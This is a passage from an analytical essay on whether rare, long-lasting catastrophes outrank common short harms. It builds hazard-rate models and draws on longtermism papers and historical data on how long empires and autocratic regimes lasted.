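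Concentration thus favours narrow measures, but it doesn't guarantee that an effective one exists. Baumann suggests that some scenarios may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there. In a footnote crediting Vinding, he adds that someone could accept his hypothesis and still prefer robust strategies, because the worst outcomes may include ones nobody has thought of.

Vinding's remaining argument is that people don't know which sources are the worst, so a narrow focus is likely to pick the wrong one. By itself, this only removes the advantage of a narrow focus. Suppose that only one of ten candidate catastrophes is possible, that its probability is 0.0001, and that each candidate is equally likely to be the possible one. In the two-rate version, completely preventing one candidate would save an average of 1.045 units, the same as making all ten a tenth less likely. The broad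 approach is better only if there is some further reason, and Vinding offers two. The first steps against each source may be the easiest, and broad research may reveal which sources matter most. If research identified the right candidate, preventing it would save 10.45 units instead of 1.045, which is a strong reason to do the research first and then narrow the focus.

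## Outcomes that grow, and prevention that only postpones

In the two-rate version, preventing the catastrophe saves 10.45 units only if its severity would have stayed at 100 and a catastrophe averted once never happens later. If severity grows, the catastrophe can do far more harm than this figure includes. Prevention achieves far less if it only postpones the catastrophe.

Both possibilities appear in a debate about longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether these effects are too hard to predict for longtermism to be true. He compares two ways to spend $1 million.

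### A health programme and a lasting difference

One option is a public health programme in poor countries. Tarsney credits it with 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health), based on an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. He uses those 10,000 years as his unit of value, so the programme scores 1.

The other option, research on pandemics that could destroy civilisation, aims to raise the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, when Tarsney's far future begins. How much good this does depends on how long the difference lasts. Suppose civilisation survives because of the research, but a war destroys it 5,000 years later. From then on, the world is as it would have been without the research. The difference also disappears if, without the research, humanity would have died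 out but another intelligent species would later have evolved and built a civilisation. He calls both kinds of event exogenous nullifying events. "Exogenous" means only that their probability doesn't depend on which option gets the money.

If nullifying events of either kind happen at a constant combined rate of r per year, then

expected value of the research = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the increase in the probability that civilisation survives the first 1,000 years, v(t) is the value that civilisation adds per year, t years into the far future, and e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by then. The integral stops when the universe, or the solar system, can no longer support intelligent life.

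In the steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and v(t) is constant. The formula is then p × s / λ, written with different letters and with a horizon of 500 million years. In the cubic growth model, people spread to other stars in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and so does the value they create. Growth slows after 1.3 million years, when they have settled the Milky Way and stars become sparser.

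Tarsney chooses most of his numbers to be unfavourable to the research. He assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for 1,000 years, its probability would rise by at least one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10^(−14). He also assumes that Earth produces 6 billion quality-adjusted life years annually and that each settled star supports 300 million people. He doesn't settle on a value for r. He is fairly confident that it is below 0.01, but sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that they would hardly matter over 100 trillion years.

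| Nullifying events per year (r) | Value of the research, steady state | Value of the research, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 1.2 | 449 billion |

The research beats the health programme in the cubic growth model if r is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event in 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks this rate is towards the high end of what is plausible. In the steady state model, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event in 83 million years, a requirement he calls extremely demanding.

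The cubic threshold is less sensitive to the other inputs than the steady state threshold is. Near the cubic threshold, the research is worth roughly 3.3 × 10^(−16) / r^4, so making p 10,000 times larger raises the threshold only tenfold. The same change would raise the steady state threshold 10,000-fold. If p were one in ten billion and Earth's yearly value were 100 times higher, the research would be the better option in the steady state model at any rate below about 0.006.

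Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about r, and gives the cubic growth model a probability of one in a thousand. If that model is right, he assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 0.000001 or lower, and otherwise sets r at 0.001. The research is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Without the possibility of a low r, it would be worth about 0.000012 times as much. Almost all of the research's estimated value therefore comes from a combination of assumptions with a one-in-a-million probability, just as almost all of it comes from the low-hazard case in the two-rate version. Tarsney is uneasy about relying on such small probabilities.

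He models a good state, the existence of civilisation, and asks how long the benefit of securing it would last. The same algebra works for a bad state if v(t) is replaced by severity and p becomes the reduction in the probability that the bad outcome begins. His thresholds don't apply to that case, because they depend on estimates of how many people live around each star and how much $1 million can improve humanity's chance of survival.

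### Severity that grows

Many bad outcomes get worse as they continue. A cruel regime may conquer its neighbours, or the population under it may increase. Suppose that severity t years after the outcome began is c × t^n, where c is a constant. The expected disvalue once the outcome has begun is

c × ∫ t^n e^(−λt) dt = c × n! / λ^(n+1).

Each integration by parts lowers the power of t by one and contributes another factor of 1/λ. If severity is constant, n is 0 and the result is c/λ. If severity grows with the cube of time, n is 3 and the result is 6c/λ^4. Halving the hazard therefore doubles the expected disvalue under constant severity and multiplies it by 16 under cubic growth. In the two-rate version, the low hazard is 1/200 of the high one, so the low-hazard case is 200 times as bad under constant severity and 1.6 billion times as bad under cubic growth.

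When severity grows over time, more of the expected harm also comes later. The share of expected disvalue that comes after the mean duration is 37% if severity is constant and 98% if it grows with the cube of time. In both cases, 63% of outcomes have ended by then.

Exponential growth has a more extreme effect. If severity starts at s and grows at rate g per year, while the chance that the outcome is still going shrinks at rate λ, the expected disvalue is s/(λ − g) when g is below λ and infinite otherwise. *High risk, low reward* gives the equivalent condition for good futures. If humanity runs a 20% risk of extinction each century, the expected value of the future is finite only if the value of a century grows by less than 25% from one century to the next.

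The next table applies these formulas to the catastrophe. In every row except the first, severity starts at 100 and reaches 200 after a century.

| Growth of severity | Expected disvalue with a known hazard of 0.02 | Expected disvalue in the two-rate version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10.45 |
| Linear | 0.75 | 1,011 |
| Quadratic | 0.75 | 200,000 |
| Cubic | 0.88 | 60 million |
| Exponential | 0.77 | infinite |

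With the known hazard, growth never raises the catastrophe's expected disvalue above that of the common harm, which is 2. In the two-rate version, even linear growth multiplies the catastrophe's expected disvalue by almost 100. Growth hardly affects short harms. If the severity of the common harm also grew linearly, doubling in a century, its expected disvalue would rise only from 2 to 2.2.

The larger numbers in the table depend on growth continuing for tens of thousands of years, which is hard to believe. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates that if income per head grew by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán includes a growth path that starts roughly exponential and then levels off at a cap, because people can reach only a limited amount of matter.

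A cap on severity limits how much growth can raise expected disvalue. If the catastrophe's severity can never exceed 1,000, ten times its starting level, its expected disvalue in the two-rate version can't exceed 104.5. On the exponential path, severity reaches this cap after about 330 years, a short time compared with 10,000 years, and the expected disvalue is about 99. For catastrophes that may last this long, knowing how bad they could eventually become is therefore more useful than knowing how fast they get worse.

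### Catastrophes that would come anyway

Preventing a catastrophe once may leave the danger in place. Soldiers can stop a coup without removing the grievances that led to it, and the next coup may succeed. Suppose the catastrophe has a 0.0001 chance of beginning in a current crisis, and if people avert it, it arrives later at a rate of ν per year.

To see what averting it achieves, compare a world where the catastrophe has just begun with one where people have averted it. The difference between the worlds lasts until the catastrophe either ends in the first world or arrives in the second. Both are nullifying events in Tarsney's sense. After either one, the two worlds have the same prospects, as long as the first world remains exposed to the danger after its catastrophe ends and any later catastrophe has the same hazard. The difference therefore disappears at a rate of λ + ν, and averting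 the catastrophe saves

s / (λ + ν)

instead of s / λ. If ν is 0.001 in the two-rate version, the difference lasts on average

0.9 / (0.02 + 0.001) + 0.1 / (0.0001 + 0.001) = 43 + 91 = 134 years.

The expected saving falls from 10.45 to 1.34, which is less than the common harm's 2. The two would be equal at a ν of about 0.0005, when an averted catastrophe would arrive after about 1,900 years on average. A background hazard of the same size would reduce the saving by the same amount, but it would do so by shortening the catastrophe. Here, each catastrophe lasts as long as before, but preventing one does less good.

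A hazard rate ν of 0.001 implies a very dangerous world, in which each later year brings ten times the risk of the present crisis. Even if ν is 0.0001, the world will spend about 91% of the distant future in catastrophe, whatever happens in the present crisis. Reducing ν would then matter far more than getting through one crisis safely.

Preventing a common harm may also only postpone it, since a town that escapes a flood this year may flood next year. If the common harm would also return at a rate of 0.001 a year, preventing it still saves 0.2 / 0.101, or 1.98 units, because the harm lasts only ten years. But common harms often return much sooner. At a rate of 0.1 a year, preventing one saves only 1 unit, and the catastrophe ranks higher again at 1.34. With ν for the catastrophe at 0.001, the ranking changes when the common harm's return rate is about 0.05, or once in 20 years.

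These results depend on what a later catastrophe would be like. The figure of 1.34 applies if every catastrophe has the same hazard, so that if this one would end slowly, the next one would too. If each catastrophe instead has its own hazard, with the same 90% and 10% chances, averting the present one saves 5.11 units and ranks above the common harm. The saving is larger because, in the low-hazard case, the present catastrophe would last 10,000 years on average, while the one that eventually replaced it would probably last about 50.

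Prevention achieves less if the catastrophe can happen only once, perhaps because survivors make sure it never returns. If the catastrophe is certain to arrive later and would last just as long, averting it now saves nothing, because future victims suffer instead of present ones. Delay is then useful only if something might remove the danger or make the catastrophe milder before it arrives.

Whether prevention only postpones a catastrophe matters more when severity grows over time. Suppose that severity increases linearly with the calendar date, as it might if the population is growing, and doubles in a century. At any given date, a catastrophe that began recently would then be as severe as one that began long before. With ν at 0.001, postponement rather than permanent prevention reduces the saving from 1,011 to 9.8, a factor of about one hundred, compared with about eight when severity is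 constant.

### High risk and the value of survival

Extinction is an extreme case because it never ends, so λ is zero. If its severity s is the v units of value lost per century, then s/λ is infinite. But averting extinction has a finite value if humanity would die out later anyway. If the risk of extinction is r per century, averting it once saves v/r, which is five centuries' worth of value when r is 20%.

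This is the reasoning behind Thorstad's argument in *High risk, low reward*. His simple model values the future at v(1 − r)/r, where v is the value of a century of human life and r is the risk of extinction in each century. An action that reduces the present century's risk by a fraction f, and leaves later risks unchanged, averts extinction with probability f × r. Getting through the century is worth v/r, counting the century itself, so the action is worth f × v regardless of r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

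If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% a century and 0.5v when it is 2%. Thorstad uses this result to argue against people who believe both that extinction risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

Even if the value of each century grows over time, reducing risk is worth much less when the risk per century is high. Suppose an action reduces this century's risk by a tenth. If the value of a century grows linearly, the action is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% a century and 50v at a risk of 0.2%. With cubic growth, the figures are 60.5v and about 75 million v. Faster growth makes survival more valuable at either risk, but it also widens the gap between the two figures from a factor of 100 to a factor of more than a million.

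Even a permanent reduction in risk may be worth little. Permanently reducing the risk from 20% to 18% per century is worth five-ninths of a century, while reducing it to 2% is worth 45 centuries.

### A time of perils

All of this assumes the risk stays high. The usual reply is that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. New technologies have given people the means to destroy themselves, but if people learn to control them, the risk will fall to a low level. Surviving the present century would then be worth much more, because a long future could follow.

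Thorstad adds this possibility to his model. The risk is r for N centuries and q in every century after that. The value of reducing the present century's risk by a fraction f becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The first term covers the dangerous period and is at most f × v. The second covers the safe period, so it is large only if people are likely to reach that period and q is very low. The table gives, in multiples of v, the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20%.

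| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the risk never fell, the action would be worth 0.1v. A short time of perils can therefore multiply the action's value by more than a thousand. A long one removes most of that gain because humanity is unlikely to reach the safe period. With 20 dangerous centuries, the chance of reaching it is only about 1%.

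Muñoz Morán counts in years instead of centuries and lets an action's effects last for any length of time. In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years. The annual risk is 0.2229% for the first century, which adds up to about one in five, and 0.01% after that. Halving the risk for five years adds about 29 years to humanity's expected future. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year, the same action would add only 2.5 years.

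The dispute is thus about whether the risk will fall soon enough and far enough. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), an early version of the argument, called the hypothesis "probably false". The later paper makes the weaker claim that three arguments for it are inconclusive.

One argument for the hypothesis is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad thinks this argument lacks detail and tests it with the example of international unity. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for all of humanity, it would be acting for 20 times as many people. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He thinks a twentyfold increase in concern would help but would fall well short of what the hypothesis requires.

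Another argument that the time of perils will be short is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them against asteroids and volcanic eruptions, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 for the next century, compared with one in six overall, mostly from human activity. Thorstad thinks people who could release a pathogen capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably also get it to a colony on Mars. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are many millennia away, too late to make the time of perils short.

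The argument he takes most seriously is that richer societies may spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a model in which better technology always raises the hazard directly, but a planner can give up some consumption to lower it. While people are poor, it makes sense to accept the risks, and the hazard rises. As they get richer, safety becomes worth more to them than further consumption, and the hazard falls. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the hazard falls so fast that its total over all time is finite, which leaves some chance that the catastrophe never happens. The result holds at any discount rate, so it doesn't depend on concern for distant generations.

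Thorstad criticised an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption as the source of the danger, when the people most worried about extinction blame new technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model meets this criticism because it makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and they seem to be right. But Thorstad also objects that real governments don't choose the best policy. Safety is a global public good, so each country bears the burden of its own precautions while most of the benefit goes to others. A model with a single planner can't resolve this objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make an exception for "sufficiently extreme policy failures" in their main claim that faster technological progress lowers the total risk.

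The economic argument is weaker for catastrophes other than extinction. A rich society has good reason to pay for its own survival, but less reason to pay for the safety of people who have no influence over its policies. If those people would be the main victims of a lasting catastrophe, growing wealth might do little to reduce the danger.

How long the danger lasts also affects the running example. With ν at 0.001 forever, averting the catastrophe saves 1.34 units. If ν drops to zero after 200 years, averting it saves 8.63, most of the original 10.45. The catastrophe ranks above the common harm as long as the danger passes within about 2,400 years. In Thorstad's argument, the risk has to stay high for only 1,000 or 2,000 years to undermine the case for preventing extinction. The limit is longer here because a ν of 0.001 a year is less than half of his 20% a century.

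### Aiming at stable states

Tarsney concludes that because low rates of nullifying events make such a difference, people who want to improve the distant future have strong reason to aim for states that are likely to last and whose alternatives are also likely to last. Preventing the catastrophe therefore achieves much only if both λ and ν are low. Prevention achieves little if the outcome is likely to arrive a century later anyway, even if it would be nearly impossible to end, or if it would soon end, even if it could begin only now.

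It is easy to produce lasting effects that don't matter. Tarsney's example is burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where it will probably still be in a million years. Among effects that do matter, he suggests that preventing extinction may be worth more than reforming institutions or changing social values, because later generations could more easily undo those changes, or make them anyway if nobody does now. If he is right, bad institutions and values also tend to have a higher λ or ν than extinction, so a catastrophe that depends on them is less likely to outrank a common harm.

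This is an intuition about institutions, and Tarsney doesn't support it with data on how long they last. He also notes that a civilisation might last for a very long time while alternating between good and bad political systems, in which case securing its survival might do little good in expectation. Similarly, a harm can end before the institution that causes it. If an empire survives for a thousand years but abandons its worst cruelties after thirty, the catastrophe's hazard is the rate at which those cruelties end.

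## Evidence on how long bad outcomes last

If the yearly chance that a catastrophe's bad outcome ends (its hazard) is known, the catastrophe ranks above the common harm only if that hazard is below 0.005. If the hazard is probably 0.02, a 1.5% chance that it is 0.0001 is enough to rank the catastrophe higher. Tarsney had only an intuition that institutions are easier to undo than extinction, but historians have start and end dates for hundreds of states and political regimes, and these dates are evidence about real hazards.

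States are only a rough stand-in for bad outcomes, but many were bad for most of the people in them. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes researchers who call many premodern states "grossly unequal and predatory". By one calculation, wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. Some state collapses left the majority of people more prosperous.

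### Empires and premodern states

Arbesman (2011) fitted several probability distributions to the lifespans of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. An exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years described them well, which is what we would expect if an empire's chance of ending did not change with its age. Two other distributions fitted better, but each needs an extra parameter, and he had no tested theory of how empires end to justify it.

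Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210 years and a standard deviation of 310. These figures are very close to what we would expect if an empire's risk of ending stayed constant as it aged, since the standard deviation would then equal the mean and the median would be 69% of it. A constant risk also implies that lifespans follow an exponential curve, and a formal test found no significant departure from one (p = 0.71). The test is lenient because the curve's mean came from the same data, and Ciliberti notes that a high p-value doesn't prove the distribution is exponential.

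He attributes the constant hazard to competition with neighbours that are also adapting, which means that past survival gives an empire no lasting advantage. An empire's size also gives little warning of its end. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they fell, while longer-lived ones shrank during the last fifth of their lives.

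If the catastrophe lasted as long as the average empire, its expected disvalue would be 2.2 using Arbesman's figure and 3.0 using Ciliberti's, compared with 2 for the common harm. The catastrophe is therefore near break-even on historical durations, without assuming hazards as low as 0.0001.

The longest-lived empires are the best place to look for unusually low hazards. Taagepera, who compiled Arbesman's data, observed that few empires or states have lasted a thousand years. If the hazard were constant and the mean lifespan were 298 years, we would expect about six of Ciliberti's 168 empires to last that long, and five did. We would expect only 0.2 to last 2,000 years, but two lasted about that long: the Pandyan dynasty in south India, and Elam in what is now Iran. This could mean that a few empires had much lower hazards than the rest. But Kemp (2024) left Elam out of *The Mortality of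 States (MOROS) Dataset*, along with 29 other polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain. Those 29 include Venice, another of Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires. The evidence for unusually low hazards therefore comes partly from cases that are hard to date or classify.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues found a different pattern in 324 premodern states. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), they used survival analysis, which studies how the risk of death changes with age. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. A second database of 291 polities gave a similar result, according to Resilience. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) contrasts this with human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years and few people live past 100. Because the risk for states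 stops rising, a few last far longer than most.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one but every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. The endings in Kemp's dataset include collapses of whole societies, changes of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, and coups that replaced one ruling family with another. Scheffer's team used an early version of this dataset. Historians may also have missed many states that fell within a few years, which would make young states look safer than they were.

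The evidence conflicts even for China alone. Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that for two millennia no dynasty lasted much more than 300 years, which suggests that the hazard rises with age. Kemp describes a study of 22 dynasties that found their lifespans follow a power law, which implies that the hazard eventually falls. Twenty-two cases are too few to settle the question.

### Rising, constant and falling hazards

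Bad outcomes with the same chance of lasting 200 years can have very different expected durations, depending on how their hazards change over time. The table compares three invented hazards. Each is constant or changes steadily for the first 200 years, then stays at its final level.

| Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 200 years | Expected duration at the start | Expected further duration at age 200 |
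|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.002 to 0.008 | 37% | 186 years | 125 years |
| Constant at 0.005 | 37% | 200 years | 200 years |
| Falls from 0.008 to 0.002 | 37% | 299 years | 500 years |

The catastrophe would rank just below the common harm under the rising hazard, equal to it under the constant one, and well above it under the falling one. If the hazard rises, evidence from outcomes that began recently makes durations look too long. Someone who observed only the early hazard of 0.002 and assumed it was constant would expect a duration of 500 years instead of 186.

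Scheffer's team suggests that environmental damage, growing inequality and extractive institutions could make states more fragile with age. *Resilience* reports that the societies of Pueblo farmers in the American Southwest went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovered more slowly each time. If inequality and extraction weaken states, the states that treat people worst may also become fragile fastest, and severe outcomes would then tend to be shorter.

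The levelling-off after 200 years may have occurred because the fragile states ended first, as weak components do in a batch, so it doesn't show that any particular state stops ageing.

### Autocratic regimes

Regimes usually end much sooner than states do. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, compared autocracies that came out of revolutions with other autocracies. They estimate that 71% of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, but only 19% of the others did. If the hazard of ending were constant, it would be 0.011 a year for revolutionary regimes and 0.055 for the others, giving mean durations of 88 and 18 years. The catastrophe's expected disvalue would then be 0.88 or 0.18, and the catastrophe would rank below the common harm either way.

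The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) gives lower averages, nearly 40 years for revolutionary autocracies and 15 for others. One likely reason for the large gap between the revolutionary figures is that some of those regimes are still in power, so their average duration so far understates how long they will last. A rise in their yearly chance of losing power after the first 30 years would also produce a gap. There have been only twenty revolutionary autocracies since 1900, so the 71% could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

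Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, examined all authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015 and found that those founded in violent social revolution were especially durable. Levitsky and Way report that revolutionary origins still predict longer survival after controlling for income, growth, oil wealth and regime type. A violent founding doesn't make every later decade severe, but this evidence counts against the assumption that cruel regimes soon provoke their own overthrow.

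*Cliophysics*, a 2010 study of how long African polities lasted, also found that the relationship between a polity's age and its risk of political change varied by country. In some countries the hazard was U-shaped. The risk was high for a new polity, then constant for a time, and then rose again as the government lost legitimacy.

All these durations depend on what counts as an ending. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz recorded 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, defining a regime by the rules that determine who can lead and whose interests count. More than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy, so counting only transitions to democracy would overstate how long regimes last by 100%. Measuring how long individual leaders last would understate it by about 50%. A harm that depends on one dictator may therefore last a quarter as long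 as one that any autocracy would continue.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) uses a lower threshold for what counts as a new regime than Geddes and colleagues do. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, but Djuve and colleagues also record endings at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the country-years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, and Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. Average duration can therefore be almost twice as long in the Geddes dataset.

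Neither count measures how long a harm lasts, because a harm can end before the regime does, or continue after it if the secret police keep torturing prisoners under new rulers. To estimate the catastrophe's hazard directly, researchers would need start and end dates for the harms themselves.

### What a few thousand years can show

Even a perfect record of past harms might not reveal a hazard as low as 0.0001. Suppose that people have watched an outcome for n years and it hasn't ended. With hazard λ, the chance of this is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the hazard is therefore

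3 / n.

After 3,000 years without an ending, the limit is 0.001 a year. It takes 30,000 years to lower the limit to 0.0001, and 300 million years to lower it to 0.00000001.

We also can't tell from a few thousand years of observation which of those two very low hazards applies. The chance of seeing no ending in 3,000 years is 74% with a hazard of 0.0001 and almost 100% with a hazard of 0.00000001, so seeing none raises the odds on the lower hazard by a factor of only 1.35. The catastrophe's expected disvalue is 100 with the first hazard and a million with the second. Someone who initially thought the lower hazard was unlikely should still think so after 3,000 years without an ending, but even at that low probability it might account for most of the expected harm.

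Pooling many cases helps more, provided that they share a hazard. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total, so their average hazard was 0.0034 a year, give or take 15%. If a tenth of them, about 17, had had a hazard of 0.0001 a year, about 14 of those would have reached 2,000 years or survived to the present. The record contains far fewer, so the two-rate version's 10% chance of a low hazard is too high for past empires.

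Even so, 168 empires are too few to rule out a 1.5% chance of a low hazard, the chance at which the catastrophe would outrank the common harm. If none of the 168 had a low hazard, the 95% upper limit on the share of empires with one would be 3/168, or 1.8%.

With the gamma model of an uncertain hazard, one formula covers all these cases. Let the initial distribution have shape a and rate b, where b is the shape divided by the mean hazard. After j endings in E years of observation,

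expected duration = (b + E) / (a + j − 1),

as long as a + j is above 1. Suppose that a is 1 and the mean hazard is 0.02, which makes b equal to 50 and the initial expected duration infinite. One ending after 300 years brings it down to 350 years. With all 168 empires included, it is 298 years, the same as the average in the data, so the initial distribution no longer matters.

This assumes that the feared catastrophe resembles past empires. Suppose someone is 95% confident that it does, and otherwise expects a hazard of 0.0001. The expected duration is then

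0.95 × 298 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 783 years,

and the 5% doubt supplies 64% of it. More data on ancient empires would sharpen the 298 but leave the 5% unchanged. Changing the 5% requires an argument about whether future regimes will end in the ways past ones did.

### Could a future regime last much longer?

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past totalitarian regimes. Those of the twentieth century either lost wars, as Nazi Germany did, or softened after a change of leader, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer neighbours for its subjects to envy. Technology might also keep it from softening, by prolonging the leader's life or by screening possible successors for loyalty. Caplan guessed that there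 was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He put the chance at 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and at 0.1% if it didn't fall.

A world government would remove the competition that Ciliberti thinks keeps an empire's hazard constant, but this might not be enough to reduce the hazard to 0.0001 a year. If rivals caused half of the average empire's hazard of 0.0034, removing them would only double its expected duration, to about 600 years. Reaching 0.0001 would require removing 97% of the average empire's hazard, or 99.8% of an ordinary autocracy's hazard of 0.055.

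Djuve and colleagues found that regimes since 1789 have most often ended through coups or changes guided by the people in power, neither of which requires a foreign rival. They also found that high incomes, economic growth and full autocracy (rather than a mix of autocracy and democracy) made breakdown less likely. A rich, fully autocratic world government might therefore be less likely to break down in a given year than most past regimes, but these findings fall far short of showing that the risk would be 99% lower.

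Longer lives for rulers might also make less difference than Caplan supposes. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. If old age had ended most reigns, that rate should have risen the longer an emperor ruled. The constant rate suggests that emperors often lost power or died for other reasons, which a cure for ageing would not remove.

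Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a stronger claim in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years or longer. Digital information can be copied and checked for errors, so the goals need not drift from one generation to the next. AI systems could also staff the army and the police, leaving no human officers to stage a coup.

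Their argument addresses the internal causes of breakdown that Caplan's world government would still face. But it covers only what such institutions could do if AI systems reliably shared the intended goals and the institution had enough power to defend itself, not how likely those conditions are to be met. Copying AI systems also means that a flaw in one may be present in all of them. Error-checking can preserve a written goal without ensuring that the systems apply it correctly in circumstances nobody imagined when writing it. Nobody has observed such an institution for even one year, and a century without failure would only lower the upper limit on its risk of failure to 3% a year.

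In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that several developments, including AI-run institutions and the settlement of space, could make the effects of this century's choices last, contrary to the view that they will fade over time. His argument requires only that early decisions keep influencing which futures are likely, not that any outcome is locked in permanently. It applies to good and bad arrangements alike, and to mild harms as well as severe ones, so by itself it doesn't move rare catastrophes above common harms in the ranking.

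### Outside causes of ending

Human extinction would end even an entrenched regime. It would also kill the regime's victims, but it does limit how long the catastrophe can last. The notes to Tarsney's paper collect estimates of this risk. The highest he knows of in the academic literature is from the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave humanity an even chance of surviving the next century. At a constant rate, this implies an extinction risk of about 0.0069 a year. In an informal survey of 19 participants at a workshop on catastrophic risks, which Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%, or about 0.0023 a year. Most other estimates imply at least 0.0001 a year.

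The table adds some of these rates to the two-rate version as a background hazard. For comparison, the first row uses Toby Ord's figure for natural causes alone, one in 10,000 per century.

| Source of the background hazard | Hazard per year | Expected duration in years | Expected disvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only (Ord) | 0.000001 | 1,035 | 10.4 |
| Lower end of most estimates | 0.0001 | 545 | 5.4 |
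| Median of the 2008 survey | 0.0023 | 82 | 0.8 |
| Rees | 0.0069 | 48 | 0.5 |

The break-even background hazard of about 0.0005 lies within the range of these estimates, so knowing that the risk is at least 0.0001 a year is not enough to decide the ranking.

The estimates are also very uncertain. Tarsney cites a 2017 paper in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the chance of extinction from misused biotechnology in the next century at between 1.6 in a million and 2%. Spread over the century, the lower figure would barely change the catastrophe's expected duration, while the upper one, about 0.0002 a year, would reduce its expected disvalue from 10.45 to about 3.8.

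Estimates for one century also don't show what the risk will be in later ones. If the background hazard were 0.0023 for 200 years and then fell to Ord's natural rate, the expected duration would be about 670 years, and the catastrophe would rank well above the common harm. The expected duration stays short only if the high hazard lasts about as long as the catastrophe might.

An entrenched regime might reduce the background hazard. Most of the estimated risk comes from human activity, such as war or engineered pathogens. A world government would have no rival states to fight, and the surveillance it uses to catch rebels might also catch someone building a weapon in a laboratory. The background hazard would then be low in the same futures where the regime is hardest to overthrow. If the background hazard were 0.0023 in the high-hazard case and 0.000001 in the low-hazard case, the expected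 disvalue would be 10.3, almost the same as with no background hazard.

However, a single government could make some dangers worse. No independent country would be left to try something else if that government mishandled an epidemic, and officials who fear punishment may hide early warnings. An outside event could also end the regime without killing everyone, for example by destroying the industry or communications it needs to keep control. Extinction estimates leave out such events, so the total risk that an outside event ends the regime may be higher than those estimates.

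At the survey's median, the regime would have to eliminate just over three-quarters of the outside hazard for the catastrophe to rank above the common harm. Preventing wars between states might achieve much of that reduction, but the regime would also have to avoid creating comparable dangers of its own for thousands of years.

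## If long durations or small probabilities count for less

Even if a regime could hold power for thousands of years, ranking it above a common harm also requires assuming that the five-thousandth year adds as much disvalue as the first and that a very small probability counts in full. In the two-rate version, the low-hazard case has an overall probability of 1 in 100,000. Someone who gives less weight to late years or small probabilities may rank the common harm higher.

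### Twice as long, twice as bad

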